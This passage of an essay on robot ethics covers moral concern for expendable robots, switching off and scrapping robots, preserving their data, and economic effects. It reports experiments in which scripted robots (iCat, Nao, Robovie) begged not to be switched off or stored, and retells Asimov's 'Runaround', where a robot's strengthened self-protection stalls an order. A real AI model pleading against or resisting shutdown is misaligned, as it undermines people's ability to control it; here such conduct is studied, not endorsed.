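| What participants read about the robots | Capacity to comprehend harm | Moral concern |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 47.2 | 51.1 |
| They wear out naturally and die | 48.6 | 49.5 |
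| They die from work in radioactive mines | 40.1 | 35.3 |

Mentioning death by itself made no detectable difference, but mentioning death caused by the work reduced moral concern by about 15 points. De Freitas and colleagues explain this by analogy with eating meat. People who eat animals but dislike hurting them can feel more comfortable by deciding that the animals don't suffer much, and earlier research found that people thought kangaroos were less capable of suffering when the animals were labeled as food. The researchers argue that people similarly deny that robots they intend to use up have minds.

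Their own analysis suggests that this is only part of the explanation. The estimated effect through the robot's capacity to comprehend harm accounted for 4.2 points of the 15.8-point difference from the control group, so about three-quarters of the drop in concern must have had another cause. Some participants may have thought it right to let a robot die in a mine that would otherwise kill a miner, a judgment that requires no self-deception about what the robot can feel.

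The study did not measure discomfort, so it can't show that participants lowered their ratings to relieve it. Participants also weren't using the robots or profiting from the mines, so they had little to feel uncomfortable about. They may have assumed that no company would build a mining robot able to dread its own death. The effect on moral concern is probably real, since it is fairly large and the researchers preregistered the study, but its cause remains uncertain.

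This only appears to contradict the evidence that attachment protects robots. The bomb technicians knew their robots might not come back, and many still grew fond of them. But a technician works for months with one machine that he has named, while the participants read a few sentences about a category of worker. The technicians also already believed their robots were machines, so they didn't need to talk themselves out of believing the robots had minds.

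A planner who orders two hundred robots from an office is more like the participants than the technicians, so planners may be too ready to use robots up and operators too reluctant. With the robots bomb squads use today, only the operators' error, of these two, could kill somebody. If engineers ever built the robots that De Freitas and colleagues describe, using them up too readily could be a great wrong, and planners would have a strong motive not to notice it.

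### Robots that welcome their own destruction

An engineer might hope to avoid that wrong by building a robot that wants to go into the mine. The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories have a more cautious design. The First Law forbids them to harm humans or let humans come to harm. The Second requires them to obey human orders unless this would break the First, and the Third requires them to protect their own existence unless this conflicts with the other two. They would therefore enter a minefield if ordered to, but would not wander into one.

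Self-preservation of this kind mainly protects the owner's investment, and setting it too high can defeat the robot's purpose. A bomb disposal robot would be useless if it backed away from anything likely to explode. In "Runaround" (1942), the makers of an expensive robot have strengthened its Third Law, which tells it to protect itself. Two men on Mercury send it to fetch selenium, which they need to survive, but they give the order casually, so it carries little weight. The danger to the robot grows as it nears the selenium pool, until its caution exactly balances the order. It then circles the pool for hours. One of the men finally has to risk his life so that the First Law, which tells the robot to protect humans, overrides everything else.

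In a robot that feels nothing, caution is only a setting that designers can turn on or off. The ethical problem arises if the robot has moral standing like ours. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a conscious space probe designed to want to dive into the sun to collect data, and to die happily doing it. They object that its designers have given it too low an opinion of its own worth. In their view, a being whose life matters as much as a human's should be able to appreciate that, and should not throw its life away for a modest benefit to someone else.

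In *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), the philosopher Steve Petersen argues that it could be permissible to build robots that want to do our chores, even if the robots are persons. A robot that loves doing laundry isn't working against its will. Its desires come from its designers, but ours also come from things we didn't choose, our genes and upbringing. The designers haven't deprived it of a better life either, because without the desire to do laundry, there would have been a different robot or none at all.

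This is a good defence of the laundry robot, which can keep doing what it loves for decades, but it is much weaker for a robot that deeply wants to be blown up. Satisfying that desire deprives the robot of every other good it might have had, and its designers chose the desire because it suited them. The same reasoning would seem to permit creating people who were eager to clear mines, and most of us would think their enthusiasm made the project worse.

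Schwitzgebel and Garza's objection does not necessarily rule out every sacrifice. People volunteer for missions that will probably kill them, and we admire them because they value their lives and could have refused. A robot with human-like standing could perhaps volunteer in the same way. It would need to understand what it was giving up and be free to refuse, and it would then be among those allowed to call off its mission. An army that wants expendable machines would do better to follow Bryson's advice and build robots that, like its current ones, cannot suffer or mind being destroyed.

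### A $150,000 robot and a 1-in-200 risk of death

Suppose a bomb squad has to inspect a suspicious package. The robot costs $150,000, Singer's figure for the loss of one military robot, and has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed, so the expected loss from sending it is $15,000. If a technician goes instead, she has a 1-in-200 chance of dying.

To compare the two, the planner needs a monetary value for the technician's risk. In 2023, the US Department of Transportation used $13.2 million per prevented death to judge whether safety measures were worth their cost. This figure is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk, added up to one prevented death, and isn't the price of a person. At that value, a 1-in-200 risk of death comes to $66,000, so the squad should send the robot.

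The decision would reverse only if the planner valued the robot at more than $660,000, which is 4.4 times its price. The answer changes with the danger to the technician:

| Technician's risk of death | Value of the risk avoided | Robot's expected loss | Robot value that would reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $132,000 | $15,000 | $1,320,000 (8.8 times its price) |
| 1 in 200 | $66,000 | $15,000 | $660,000 (4.4 times) |
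| 1 in 1,000 | $13,200 | $15,000 | Already reversed at its price |

In the last row, sending the technician is $1,800 cheaper. Most commanders would still send the robot, with good reason. The calculation omits injuries, which are more likely than death, and the 1 in 1,000 chance is a guess that could easily be too low. A planner might reply that the money used to replace robots could save more lives if spent on better armour. That is a fair point about a budget for thousands of missions, but saving $1,800 is a poor reason to make someone walk up to a bomb.

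The estimate should also allow for breakdowns. If the robot fails one time in five and the technician has to go after all, it removes only four-fifths of her risk, worth $52,800, but the squad should still send it. Losing the robot may also cost more than its price. If the squad has no spare and would have to deal with the next device by hand, at the same 1-in-200 risk, each loss costs $216,000 and the expected loss rises to $21,600. Wade had this danger in mind when he kept Fido charged, and the estimate should include it because it is a danger to people.

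Suppose the planner thinks the robot has some moral standing. With the original figures, she would have to add $510,000 to the robot's price to account for this before her decision reversed, about 4 per cent of the value placed on preventing a human death. If she gave the robot a tenth of a person's standing, as the firefighter did for the sake of argument, she would have to send the technician. Even a small weight can change the decision because the robot is twenty times as likely to be destroyed as the technician is to die.

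Operators could produce the same result on some missions without anyone deciding on a weight. If a squad did 12 of every 100 jobs by hand because it was fond of its robot, the same share as in the simulation, it would lose on average about one more technician in every 1,700 jobs. No single job would look like a mistake, so the planner could notice the pattern only by recording how often each team holds its robot back, and why.

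The team's distress at losing a robot is a real harm, and a considerate planner could take it into account. To justify sending the technician, she would have to value avoiding that distress at more than $510,000 for each robot lost.

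## Switching off and scrapping a robot

A robot that isn't destroyed at work still wears out, and somebody has to decide what to do with it. Aya can keep HK-12 in the hall without its battery, but a care home with several broken robots and one cupboard will eventually need the space. The manager could switch a robot off or have it shredded. People may use "killing" for either, although only shredding is irreversible.

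### Five ways to stop using a robot

Switching a robot off stops its program and cuts the power to its motors, but the robot keeps its saved data, such as a map of the building. Storing it means leaving it off with no set date for restarting it. Erasing it, usually through a factory reset, removes its records and whatever it has learned. The owner can also take it apart to repair other robots, or destroy it.

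| What the owner does | What is lost | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Switches the robot off | Only work it had not saved | Yes, at once |
| Stores it | Nothing at first, but the battery and memory chips deteriorate | Yes, usually for some years |
| Erases its memory | Everything it has recorded or learned | Only from a copy |
| Takes it apart | Its body | In theory, until the parts are in other robots |
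| Destroys it | Its body, and any data stored only there | No, though a copy of the data might run in another body |

A robot can lose its memory and keep its body, or the reverse. If a care home resets a robot and gives it to another home, the robot works as well as before but no longer recognizes anyone. If the home copies the memory and then crushes the robot, the names and habits it learned remain on a disk. An owner who asks a recycler to scrap a robot should therefore give separate instructions for the body and the data.

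### Whether any of them resembles death

*It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) reports that when vandals destroyed hitchBOT, a talking robot that travelled by hitchhiking, people wrote that someone had killed or even murdered it. The paper also reports that some researchers call switching a robot off a "temporary death". General anaesthesia seems a closer comparison, because the patient wakes up with her memories intact.

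Storage is harder to classify. Suppose an owner puts a robot in a cupboard, intending to start it again, but never does. If the robot had experiences worth having, it would lose as much of its future as if it had been shredded. The only advantage of storage is that somebody might still restart it.

Erasing the only copy of a robot's memory comes closest to death, because the memory can't be recovered. People can dispute whether crushing the body after copying the memory also ends the robot, just as they can dispute whether HK-12 survives being moved into a new body.

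Death is usually bad for someone because it takes away good things they would otherwise have had. A robot that feels and wants nothing has no such things to lose. Erasing its memory would be like burning a diary, which may be a serious loss to the people who wanted to read it.

### Switching off a robot that begs

The best-known experiment on switching off a robot is reported in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007). Participants played the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with an expressive face. Depending on the group, iCat gave clever or useless suggestions, and either offered them politely or insisted on its turn. Participants had already read that switching iCat off would erase its memory and personality forever.

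The experimenter then told them over a walkie-talkie to turn iCat off with a dial. It begged them not to, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial. They all eventually switched it off, but those who had played with a clever and agreeable iCat took 34.5 seconds on average, compared with 11.8 seconds for a stupid and disagreeable one. The averages were 15.3 seconds when it was only clever and 17.7 when it was only agreeable.

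The threefold difference is based on only 38 of the 49 participants, the number Bartneck and colleagues could analyse, with eight to eleven in each group. The effect of intelligence only just reached significance (p = .048). They also treated hesitation as a sign that people saw iCat as alive, without asking participants whether they did. Someone who had enjoyed the game might have waited to hear what iCat would say next. Because iCat begged in every group, the experiment can't show whether begging makes a difference.

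In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and playing a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept to the task with others. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch Nao off if they liked. Nao cried out to about half of them that it was scared and asked them not to switch it off.

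After this objection, 13 of 43 people left Nao on. When it stayed silent, only 1 of 42 did. The objection also delayed those who did switch it off, but mainly when Nao had been businesslike:

| Nao's earlier behaviour | Average delay after an objection | Average delay without one |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Businesslike | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

Horstmann and colleagues had expected the sociable robot to cause the longer delay. They suggest that a sudden plea from a machine that had never mentioned feelings surprised people and made them think. The 14.4-second average may also be largely due to a few very slow people, because the times in that group varied enormously.

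The 14 people who left Nao on could give more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had a free choice, two wondered whether it would go on talking to them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. Most of them therefore seem to have responded to Nao as something with feelings or wishes, but a few gave reasons that would also apply to any unfamiliar machine.

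The Nao experiment is the closest to a replication of the iCat experiment, and their results agree only in part. The robot's behaviour again changed how long people hesitated, but liking the robot did not slow them down as it had with iCat. People liked the sociable Nao more and felt more stress after the choice, but they did not hesitate longer. Oberlender and Erel also cite Őrsi and colleagues (2024), who found that people with positive attitudes to robots were more likely to grant a robot's request to stay on. This fits the results with Nao, whose objection made no detectable difference to how quickly people with strongly negative attitudes switched it off.

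A robot can seem to die even if it has no face or voice. Oberlender and Erel asked 40 students to sort screws beside an industrial arm, which leaned over as if it were interested, and then to turn it off. For half of them, all its motors cut out at once, as they do in most robots. For the other half, the arm slowly folded in on itself first. All 40 described the movement in terms used for living things. Most of those who saw the sudden stop said it was as if the arm had died, while most of those who saw it fold said it went to sleep.

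Both groups switched the arm off, which is reversible, so the impression of death must have come from the way it moved. A manufacturer could spare people some distress by programming a gentler movement. But students also rated the folding arm as more likeable and more alive, so an owner who is comfortable switching it off every night may find it harder to scrap.

### Obeying an order to destroy a robot

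People sometimes destroy a robot even when they are reluctant to. In *To kill a mockingbird robot* (Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues, 2007), 25 students played for three minutes with a Microbug, a cheap crawling robot that follows a torch. A computer then announced that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence. The experimenter gave each student a hammer and told them to kill the robot before it could pass on its genes, repeating the instruction to anyone who hesitated.

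All 25 obeyed, although some protested that the robot was innocent or that this was inhumane, and almost all giggled or laughed while they did it. On average, they struck 3.4 times if the robot followed the torch well and 9.6 times if it wandered about. The difference is hard to interpret because fewer blows might mean reluctance, but Bartneck and colleagues noticed that some people seemed to strike once, very hard, to get it over with. The researchers had meant to measure hesitation too, but the camera failed to record the sound.

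*Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) describes an experiment modelled on Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, in which people thought they were giving a stranger electric shocks. Bartneck and Hu replaced the stranger with a robot that shook its arms, said the shocks hurt and asked the participant to stop. All 20 participants went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40 per cent in the version of Milgram's experiment that the researchers copied. Participants seemed to feel sorry for the robot, but they all continued when the experimenter pressed them to.

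Their compassion was probably not shallow. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, by Riddoch and Cross (2021), adults in Glasgow spent ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, before the experimenter gave them a mallet and told them to hit it on the head. She stopped them as soon as they stood up to do it. Most of the 65 participants made no protest, but when asked afterwards what they had been thinking, many said they had not wanted to hit it.

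Some participants hesitated because they saw Pepper as a social being. Others worried about the cost, doubted that the mallet was real or needed time to take in the instruction. The experimenter's authority also influenced them. So a person may feel sorry for a robot and still obey an instruction to hit it, because she assumes that its owner has the right to break it, that a university would not allow anything terrible, or that refusing would be embarrassing. Her hesitation partly reflects how the act feels to her, but she hits the robot because of what she thinks the situation requires.

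If this is right, people should refuse more often when refusing is easy, and the results roughly fit:

| Experiment | Robot | What the researchers did | How many went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and Hu | Robot learner | Ordered shocks and urged anyone who wanted to stop | 20 of 20 |
| Bartneck and colleagues | Microbug | Ordered people to smash it and urged anyone who hesitated | 25 of 25 |
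| Bartneck and colleagues | iCat, begging | Gave one instruction from another room | 38 of 38 |
| Horstmann and colleagues | Nao, objecting | Said people could switch it off if they liked | 30 of 43 |
| Horstmann and colleagues | Nao, silent | Said people could switch it off if they liked | 41 of 42 |

The experiments also differed in the robot, the task and the cover story, so pressure may not explain the whole pattern. The iCat result stands out because participants complied after one instruction. Bartneck and colleagues report that these participants were alone with iCat and that nobody pressed them, although Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* says an observing scientist forced them to comply.

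Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes an experiment in which Wieringa let people choose between shaking a robot and doing a boring task. Most were happy to shake a silent robot, but chose the boring task once it made pitiful sounds. If a manager tells a carer to take the lounge robot to the skip without offering an alternative, he should not treat her obedience as evidence that she doesn't mind. He could ask her, and let somebody else do it if she would rather not.

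### Children who watched a robot go into a closet

Storing a robot can seem wrong too. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) introduced 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 to a humanoid robot called Robovie. It showed them an aquarium, played a guessing game with them and asked for a hug. An experimenter interrupted the game to tell Robovie that nobody needed it any more, then led it to a closet. Robovie said that this was unfair and that it was scared of the dark. A hidden operator was controlling the robot, but when an interviewer suggested this to the children, 81 per cent rejected the idea.

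When asked afterwards, 54 per cent of the children said it was not all right to put Robovie in the closet. Almost all (98 per cent) said it would not be all right to do this to a person, and none objected to doing it to a broom. The 15-year-olds were the least likely to object to Robovie's treatment, at 37 per cent. But hardly any of the children had said anything while Robovie was being put in the closet, so they too could disapprove without intervening.

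The researchers also asked about scrapping, telling the children to imagine that aliens had come to an Earth with no people left on it, only robots like Robovie, and had decided to crush Robovie and recycle the material. This time 79 per cent objected. In the same story, 63 per cent said the aliens should not sell Robovie, whereas only 11 per cent thought a person could not sell it. The children may have sided with Earth's robots against the invaders, so we can't infer that four in five would object if their parents recycled a robot.

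### Aibo's repairs, funerals and foster homes

Sony's robot dog Aibo has tested owners' feelings over a much longer time. Sony began selling it in 1999, stopped making it in 2006 and ended repairs in March 2014. An owner whose dog broke down after that had to find someone else to repair it or give up on it.

Many Aibo owners turned to A-Fun, a Japanese company of former Sony engineers that repairs old electronics. No new parts were for sale, so A-Fun relied on owners to give up Aibos that were beyond repair and took parts from those. Before taking the parts, the company held funerals at Kofukuji, a Buddhist temple in Isumi, east of Tokyo. In April 2018, priests chanted over 114 Aibos laid out in rows, each tagged with the name of the family it came from. By then the temple had held services for about 800 Aibos.

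The funerals had a practical use, since an owner who would never have sent her Aibo to a spare-parts dealer might give it up after a priest had prayed for it. They don't prove that owners thought the robots could suffer, since temples in Japan also hold services for old dolls and broken sewing needles. Kahn and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 3,000 posts on Aibo forums, in which 60 per cent of members wrote of their robot dog as having mental states, but only 12 per cent of posts treated it as having moral standing. But the posts date from 2003 or earlier, before any owners had to part with an Aibo because no one could repair it.

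The custom extends beyond Aibo. Oberlender and Erel describe interviews by Kamino and colleagues with robot owners, who often called repairs "treatment" or "hospitalization". Robot companies responded by sending owners regular updates on the repair and offering a funeral if it failed.

Sony released a new Aibo in January 2018. It later started a scheme in Japan to take back dogs whose owners no longer use them, restore them and place them with "foster parents" such as hospitals and care homes. If the dog still works, this is clearly better than taking it apart, because somebody gets to use it, and it may also comfort the first owner. But Sony should not pass one family's pictures on to strangers, and if it erases them, the hospital will receive the old body without the years of shared history. An owner who wants her companion to live on should ask Sony what it will erase before she gives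 the dog away.

### Reasons for care, and for keeping the data

The simplest reason to scrap a robot carefully is respect for the people who cared about it. The Outline's *Why do we get sad when robots die?*, an essay by the philosopher JJ Lang, describes the gun salute that American soldiers in Iraq gave a bomb disposal robot called Boomer. Lang suggests that the funeral honoured what Boomer had done for the soldiers, but points out that a water cooler is useful too and nobody would bury one with honours. The difference seems to be that the soldiers had depended on Boomer for their lives. On this account, Boomer need not have had moral standing, and if the soldiers had preferred to scrap it without a ceremony, nobody would have wronged it.

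Indirect duties give a second reason. Suppose the staff of a care home celebrate the arrival of a new robot by taking turns to hit the old one with a hammer. It is uncertain whether this would make them rougher with residents, as is the link between cruelty to robots and cruelty to people. But the sight might frighten or upset residents who had said good morning to that robot for years, and the staff owe it to them not to cause that.

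The third reason is that the robot might be able to feel, or might have interests that nobody has recognised. This supports keeping its data, because mistakenly erasing the data would be harder to correct than mistakenly keeping it. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman recommend storing enough information about the most advanced AI systems to reconstruct them later. Ideally, developers would save the full state of each running copy when they end it. If that costs too much, they should keep enough information to reconstruct that state.

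In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, adopted part of this idea. It committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds. Anthropic said that models might have morally relevant experiences or preferences, but it also gave reasons that don't depend on this, such as users' attachment to particular models and the value of old models for research.

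A model's weights are the same in every conversation. They correspond to the software shared by all household robots of the same type. Keeping only that software would let a future engineer build another HK-12, but the new robot would lack what the original had learned about Aya's children. If the individual robot matters, the owner also has to keep what it learned.

If the robot could suffer, preserving its data could also do harm, because whoever held the copy could run it many times in miserable conditions. A copy that nobody ever starts does the robot no good. So keeping the data postpones the decision, and is worth doing only if somebody might later have better evidence and a reason to act on it.

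### Objections to keeping and mourning robots

The practical objections to keeping a robot's body are much stronger than those to keeping its data. One disk can hold the memories of many household robots, whose bodies would fill a warehouse. The bodies also contain metals and working motors that someone could reuse, and old lithium batteries that can catch fire. Owners who keep a dead robot may deprive someone else of a part needed to repair theirs, as the Aibo repairs showed.

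The argument from uncertainty can also apply too widely. If the slightest chance of sentience is a reason to preserve a machine's data, then there is a reason to preserve the data of every phone and robot vacuum cleaner. Bostrom and Shulman partly avoid this problem by limiting their recommendation to the most advanced systems. For a robot that chooses from a few hundred recorded sentences, the owner's wishes are a much better reason to keep a copy than the robot's possible feelings.

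Privacy is the most serious objection. A robot that has lived with people may have recorded them undressing, arguing or falling ill, and those people have a strong interest in having the recordings erased. But the robot's memories of people may be what makes it this robot and not another of the same model, so an owner can't always fully protect the people and fully preserve the robot. The people's privacy should take priority as long as there is good evidence that they can be harmed and none that the robot can.

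Critics might also say that funerals encourage a false belief. A child who watches a priest pray for a robot dog may conclude that it felt pain, and a company could use that belief to sell expensive farewells. The needle ceremonies suggest that adults can honour an object without believing that it feels anything. The danger is greater for young children and people with dementia, so whoever leads the farewell should thank the robot for what it did and not say that it is suffering or watching over the mourners.

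### Retiring a care home's robot

Suppose a care home has had a talking robot called Pip in its lounge for six years. Its neck motor has failed, and the manufacturer no longer sells the part. Five of the 40 residents talk to Pip every day. One of them, Mrs Hale, has dementia and says good night to it. The manager should take the steps she can reverse before the ones she can't.

| Step | What the home does | How it can fail |
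|---|---|---|
| Tell people | Tells staff first, then residents and families, two weeks ahead | A carer says Pip is on holiday, and Mrs Hale keeps asking when it will be back |
| Switch Pip off | Uses its normal resting movement, with anyone who wants to be there | Someone pulls the plug and Pip's arms drop in front of the residents |
| Store it for four weeks | Takes out the battery and locks Pip away, in case anyone objects | Everyone forgets about it, and the cupboard becomes permanent |
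| Copy the data | Saves the software and learned settings, then tests the copy on another Pip | The copy needs a password that only the manufacturer has |
| Erase the rest | Clears Pip, its memory card and its account with the manufacturer | A factory reset leaves recordings on the card or the company's servers |
| Dispose of the body | Sends working parts to a repairer and the rest to an electronics recycler | The recycler sells Pip whole, or a relative finds its head in a skip |
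| Keep a record | Notes who decided, where the copy is and when to review it | The copy outlasts anyone who knows why the home kept it |

Pip holds 120 gigabytes of data. Sound and video from the lounge take up 100, the software takes up 19, and the remaining gigabyte holds what Pip learned, such as names and how loudly to speak to each resident. At an assumed price of €0.02 per gigabyte per month, keeping everything would cost €28.80 a year, and keeping only the software and what Pip learned would cost €4.80. The home could easily afford either. It should erase the recordings because they capture residents in their own home, along with visitors, and many of these people never agreed to have the recordings kept for years.

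The last gigabyte is harder to deal with because it includes personal information, such as the note that Mrs Hale needs Pip to speak up. That note is about her health, and it is also part of what distinguished this Pip from every other. The manager should ask each resident, or whoever is entitled to decide for them, whether the home may keep their settings, and delete the settings of anyone who refuses. Nothing suggests that Pip can feel, so the manager need not keep the settings for its sake, but she might keep them for the residents if the home plans to buy another Pip.

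If staff spend eight hours on all this at €25 an hour, their time costs €200, and storing the 20 gigabytes for ten years adds €48. Most of the money pays for talking with residents and checking that the recordings are gone. If the manager has to save money, she should drop the copy before the conversations or the check.

Mrs Hale may still look for Pip at bedtime. A carer can tell her truthfully that it broke and nobody could mend it. If she keeps forgetting and the news upsets her each time, he need not keep repeating it. He can ask her what she used to say to Pip, and say good night to her himself.

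## Effects on prices, sales and service

If one carer cannot bring herself to throw Pip away, the effect on its manufacturer will be negligible, but if thousands of owners keep their robots for an extra year, sales will fall. Tanibe and colleagues predicted economic effects without describing them. Nobody seems to have traced one from an owner's feelings to a company's finances, though there is some evidence for separate steps. In the table, "observed" means that someone has recorded the effect with real robots, "inferred" means that it follows from such a record, and "conjectured" means that it is only plausible.

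| Possible effect | Status | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Owners keep robots longer | Observed in a few families | Families kept reading robots that their children had outgrown |
| Owners want more repairs | Observed, but their motives are uncertain | Owners of discontinued robots looked for batteries and unofficial repairers |
| Fewer used robots go on sale | Inferred | Families can't sell the robots they keep |
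| Attached owners buy used robots | Observed in one group | Some owners of a discontinued robot bought more of them |
| Robots that people bond with sell for more | Conjectured | Nobody seems to have compared prices |
| Buyers avoid robots for work that looks cruel | Conjectured | The nearest experiment points the other way |

*I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites a four-year study of 19 families who had a robot that helped children read. Eighteen still had it after the children grew too old for it, and families kept it charged and on display. A family can keep an old robot and still buy another, so keeping one doesn't necessarily mean putting off a purchase.

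When SoftBank's support for its humanoid robots declined, official batteries sold out. According to HRI Podcast's *Aldebaran Again* (2022), owners of Nao and Pepper looked for other suppliers, and a market in unofficial repairs and spare parts appeared. Aibo's owners had already gone to independent engineers. These repairs are weak evidence that owners feel moral concern for their robots, because a laboratory that has paid for a Pepper wants it to work whether or not anyone there is fond of it.

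Attachment could raise or lower the price of used robots. Owners who won't part with their robots reduce the supply, but buyers may not want a companion that recognizes another family's children. The Verge's *Jibo, the social robot that was supposed to die, is getting a second life* (2020) reports that some owners of Jibo, a talking tabletop robot, bought extra second-hand ones after learning that its servers would close. The article doesn't give the prices they paid.

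A bond mostly forms after the sale, so it should affect what owners pay for repairs and services more than what they pay for the robot. Jibo cost $899, about 18 times as much as some smart speakers that could do more. Customers ordered around 6,000 during its 2014 crowdfunding campaign, before Amazon released its first smart speaker, so those orders don't show how much more they would have paid for Jibo's charm than for a speaker. Jibo's maker closed despite raising more than $70 million. IEEE Spectrum's *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri* compares the failures of such companies to that of the Apple Newton, an early handheld computer that cost too much for what it did.

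The last conjecture is the weakest because, in the experiment about radioactive mines, people cared less about robots once they knew the work would kill them. A mining company might therefore meet less resistance than expected.

### Six years instead of five

Suppose customers own 100,000 of a company's household robots and replace each one after five years, so the company sells 20,000 replacements a year. If owners grow attached to their robots and keep them for six years, it sells about 16,700, or 17 per cent fewer. At €1,000 per robot, its yearly income from replacements falls from €20 million to about €16.7 million.

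Repairs could make up the missing €3.3 million. About 16,700 robots now reach the end of their fifth year annually, and the company would recover the full amount if each owner paid it €200 for a repair that kept the robot working for a sixth year. Cheaper repairs might be enough to restore profit. If the company makes €250 on each new robot, it needs to make only €50 on each repair, which it would do by charging €125 at a 40 per cent margin.

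However, owners can take their robots to independent workshops. If these workshops did half of the €200 repairs, the company would recover only half of the lost income. It would then have a motive to withhold spare parts or lock the software, which would make the robots harder to keep and their owners angrier.

Sales would also fall unevenly. If the robots' ages were evenly spread and every owner switched at once to replacing them after six years, the company would sell no replacements in the first year and 20,000 in each of the next five. Real owners would change more gradually, but a small company with little cash could still fail before the repair income arrived.

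Attachment might also bring in customers. If 120,000 households owned a robot and each kept it for six years, the company would again sell 20,000 a year. So knowing exactly how much longer attached owners keep their robots is not enough to tell whether the manufacturer would gain or lose.

### Robots behind the counter

Moral attitudes may also affect shops that use robots to serve customers. In the first five studies in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas and colleagues asked how people would react to robots. The robots in four of these studies were indistinguishable from humans. Nobody sells such robots, so the researchers showed participants photographs of people and described them as robots.

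In Study 1, 204 participants saw either a real humanlike robot or a human. The researchers told some of those who saw a human that it was an advanced robot. On a scale from 0 to 10, comfort averaged 4.30 for the real robots, 5.67 for the supposed robots and 7.01 for the humans. The supposed robots and the humans were the same people in the same photographs, so the label caused the difference between their ratings.

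In Study 2, 301 people rated how comfortable they would be in a pharmacy with a human employee (9.11), a perfectly humanlike robot (5.35) or an existing robot called Erica (3.92). They rated the human 8.60 for having consciousness and a soul, and the perfectly humanlike robot 1.68. In Study 3, 201 people read about a health shop whose robots could do everything human employees could, but they rated the service 5.27 with the robot and 6.83 with the human. A statistical analysis linked the gap to a belief that robots aren't living things and therefore lack consciousness, empathy and a soul.

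De Freitas and colleagues call this anti-robot speciesism, by analogy with giving animals less moral weight because of their species. The name implies prejudice, but a customer who doubts that a robot is conscious may be reasoning carefully, since a robot could pass for human in every conversation and still have no inner life. It is harder to see why that doubt should make her less willing to buy aspirin from the robot.

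In Study 4, researchers tried to change what people believed about robot minds. Two hundred participants watched a professor argue that robots either could or could not have conscious minds, then wrote down why the argument was probably true. They all then saw the robot Erica. Those who heard that robots could have minds expected to be more comfortable in a shop where it worked (5.11 against 3.88) and were more interested in having it as a companion (3.50 against 1.87). They also felt more strongly that such robots blurred the line between humans and machines.

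The results are weak evidence that customers who perceive a mind in a robot will buy more. Even the higher companion score was low, and having to defend the professor's argument may have influenced the ratings. Only one measure involved real money, a $1 donation that participants could direct to an organisation that promoted humanlike robots or one that opposed them. Half of those who had heard the case for robot minds chose the first, compared with 40 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .201).

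Study 5 is the most relevant to moral standing because it measured people's moral views two days before they judged a robot. Participants rated statements such as "Morally, robots will always count for less than humans". The 610 people in the final sample then rated how comfortable they would be with an employee, and how likely they would be to visit the shop and recommend it. Their ratings averaged 5.67 for a perfectly humanlike robot and 6.44 for a human.

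The gap appeared only among people who ranked robots well below humans. These people, about 65 per cent of the sample, scored above 4.4 out of 10 on the speciesism scale and rated the robot 1.27 points lower than the human. The rest rated the two about equally. A third group judged a "human" employee and then learned that it was a robot. Their second ratings averaged 5.53, and their moral views made no detectable difference to those ratings. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that this group may have felt deceived, which is a good reason for a shop to say from the start that its assistant is a robot.

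These results suggest that robot service would become easier to sell if more people believed robots had moral standing. But the same customers might object to a shop that ran its robots all night or scrapped them after a year. Study 5 didn't test for such objections.

No one in the study chose between two shops. Customers who give the robot a low score may still use it if the pharmacy is open at midnight or charges less, and those who score it highly may live too far away to use it. People may also get used to robot assistants after a few visits. A chain of shops could learn more by putting today's robots in randomly chosen branches and comparing revenue with the other branches over a year.

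### Jibo's long goodbye

Owners of Jibo and of Moxie, a companion robot for children, actually faced losing a service, because both robots depended on servers that their makers could no longer afford to run.

Jibo Inc. shipped its first robots in September 2017 and sold its assets to an investment firm in November 2018. According to Zeus News' *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart*, the company never emailed customers to say that it was closing or when their robots might stop working. The new owner kept the servers running, but nobody fixed faults, so functions failed one by one. The writer, who had reviewed Jibo for WIRED, found that his robot first stopped giving commute times and then, on some days, the news. He knew the robot wasn't sentient but felt that he "owed him a little hospice", so he and his wife spent more time with it.

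According to Xconomy's *Jibo's Last Dance, and the Social Robot's Hope for the Afterlife*, dozens of former employees returned to the office for a weekend in 2018 to write a farewell message and dance that Jibo could perform without its servers. They considered letting owners move its personality to their phones, but lacked the resources. Rich Sadowsky, the former head of security, opposed releasing the software because owners would have to protect the robots from hackers themselves.

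In early 2019 Jibo began telling owners that its servers would soon close. Hundreds of robots may have received the update with this message before word came that the decision was not final and the update was withdrawn. Some owners heard their robot say goodbye and found it still working the next morning, while others never heard the message.

The servers stayed on, and in 2020 the technology company NTT Disruption announced that it had bought Jibo. NTT Disruption's president told The Verge that existing robots would keep working while the company developed new uses in hospitals and schools. Bartneck reports in *Jibo is dead (again)* that NTT Disruption closed in 2023, and Jibo with it.

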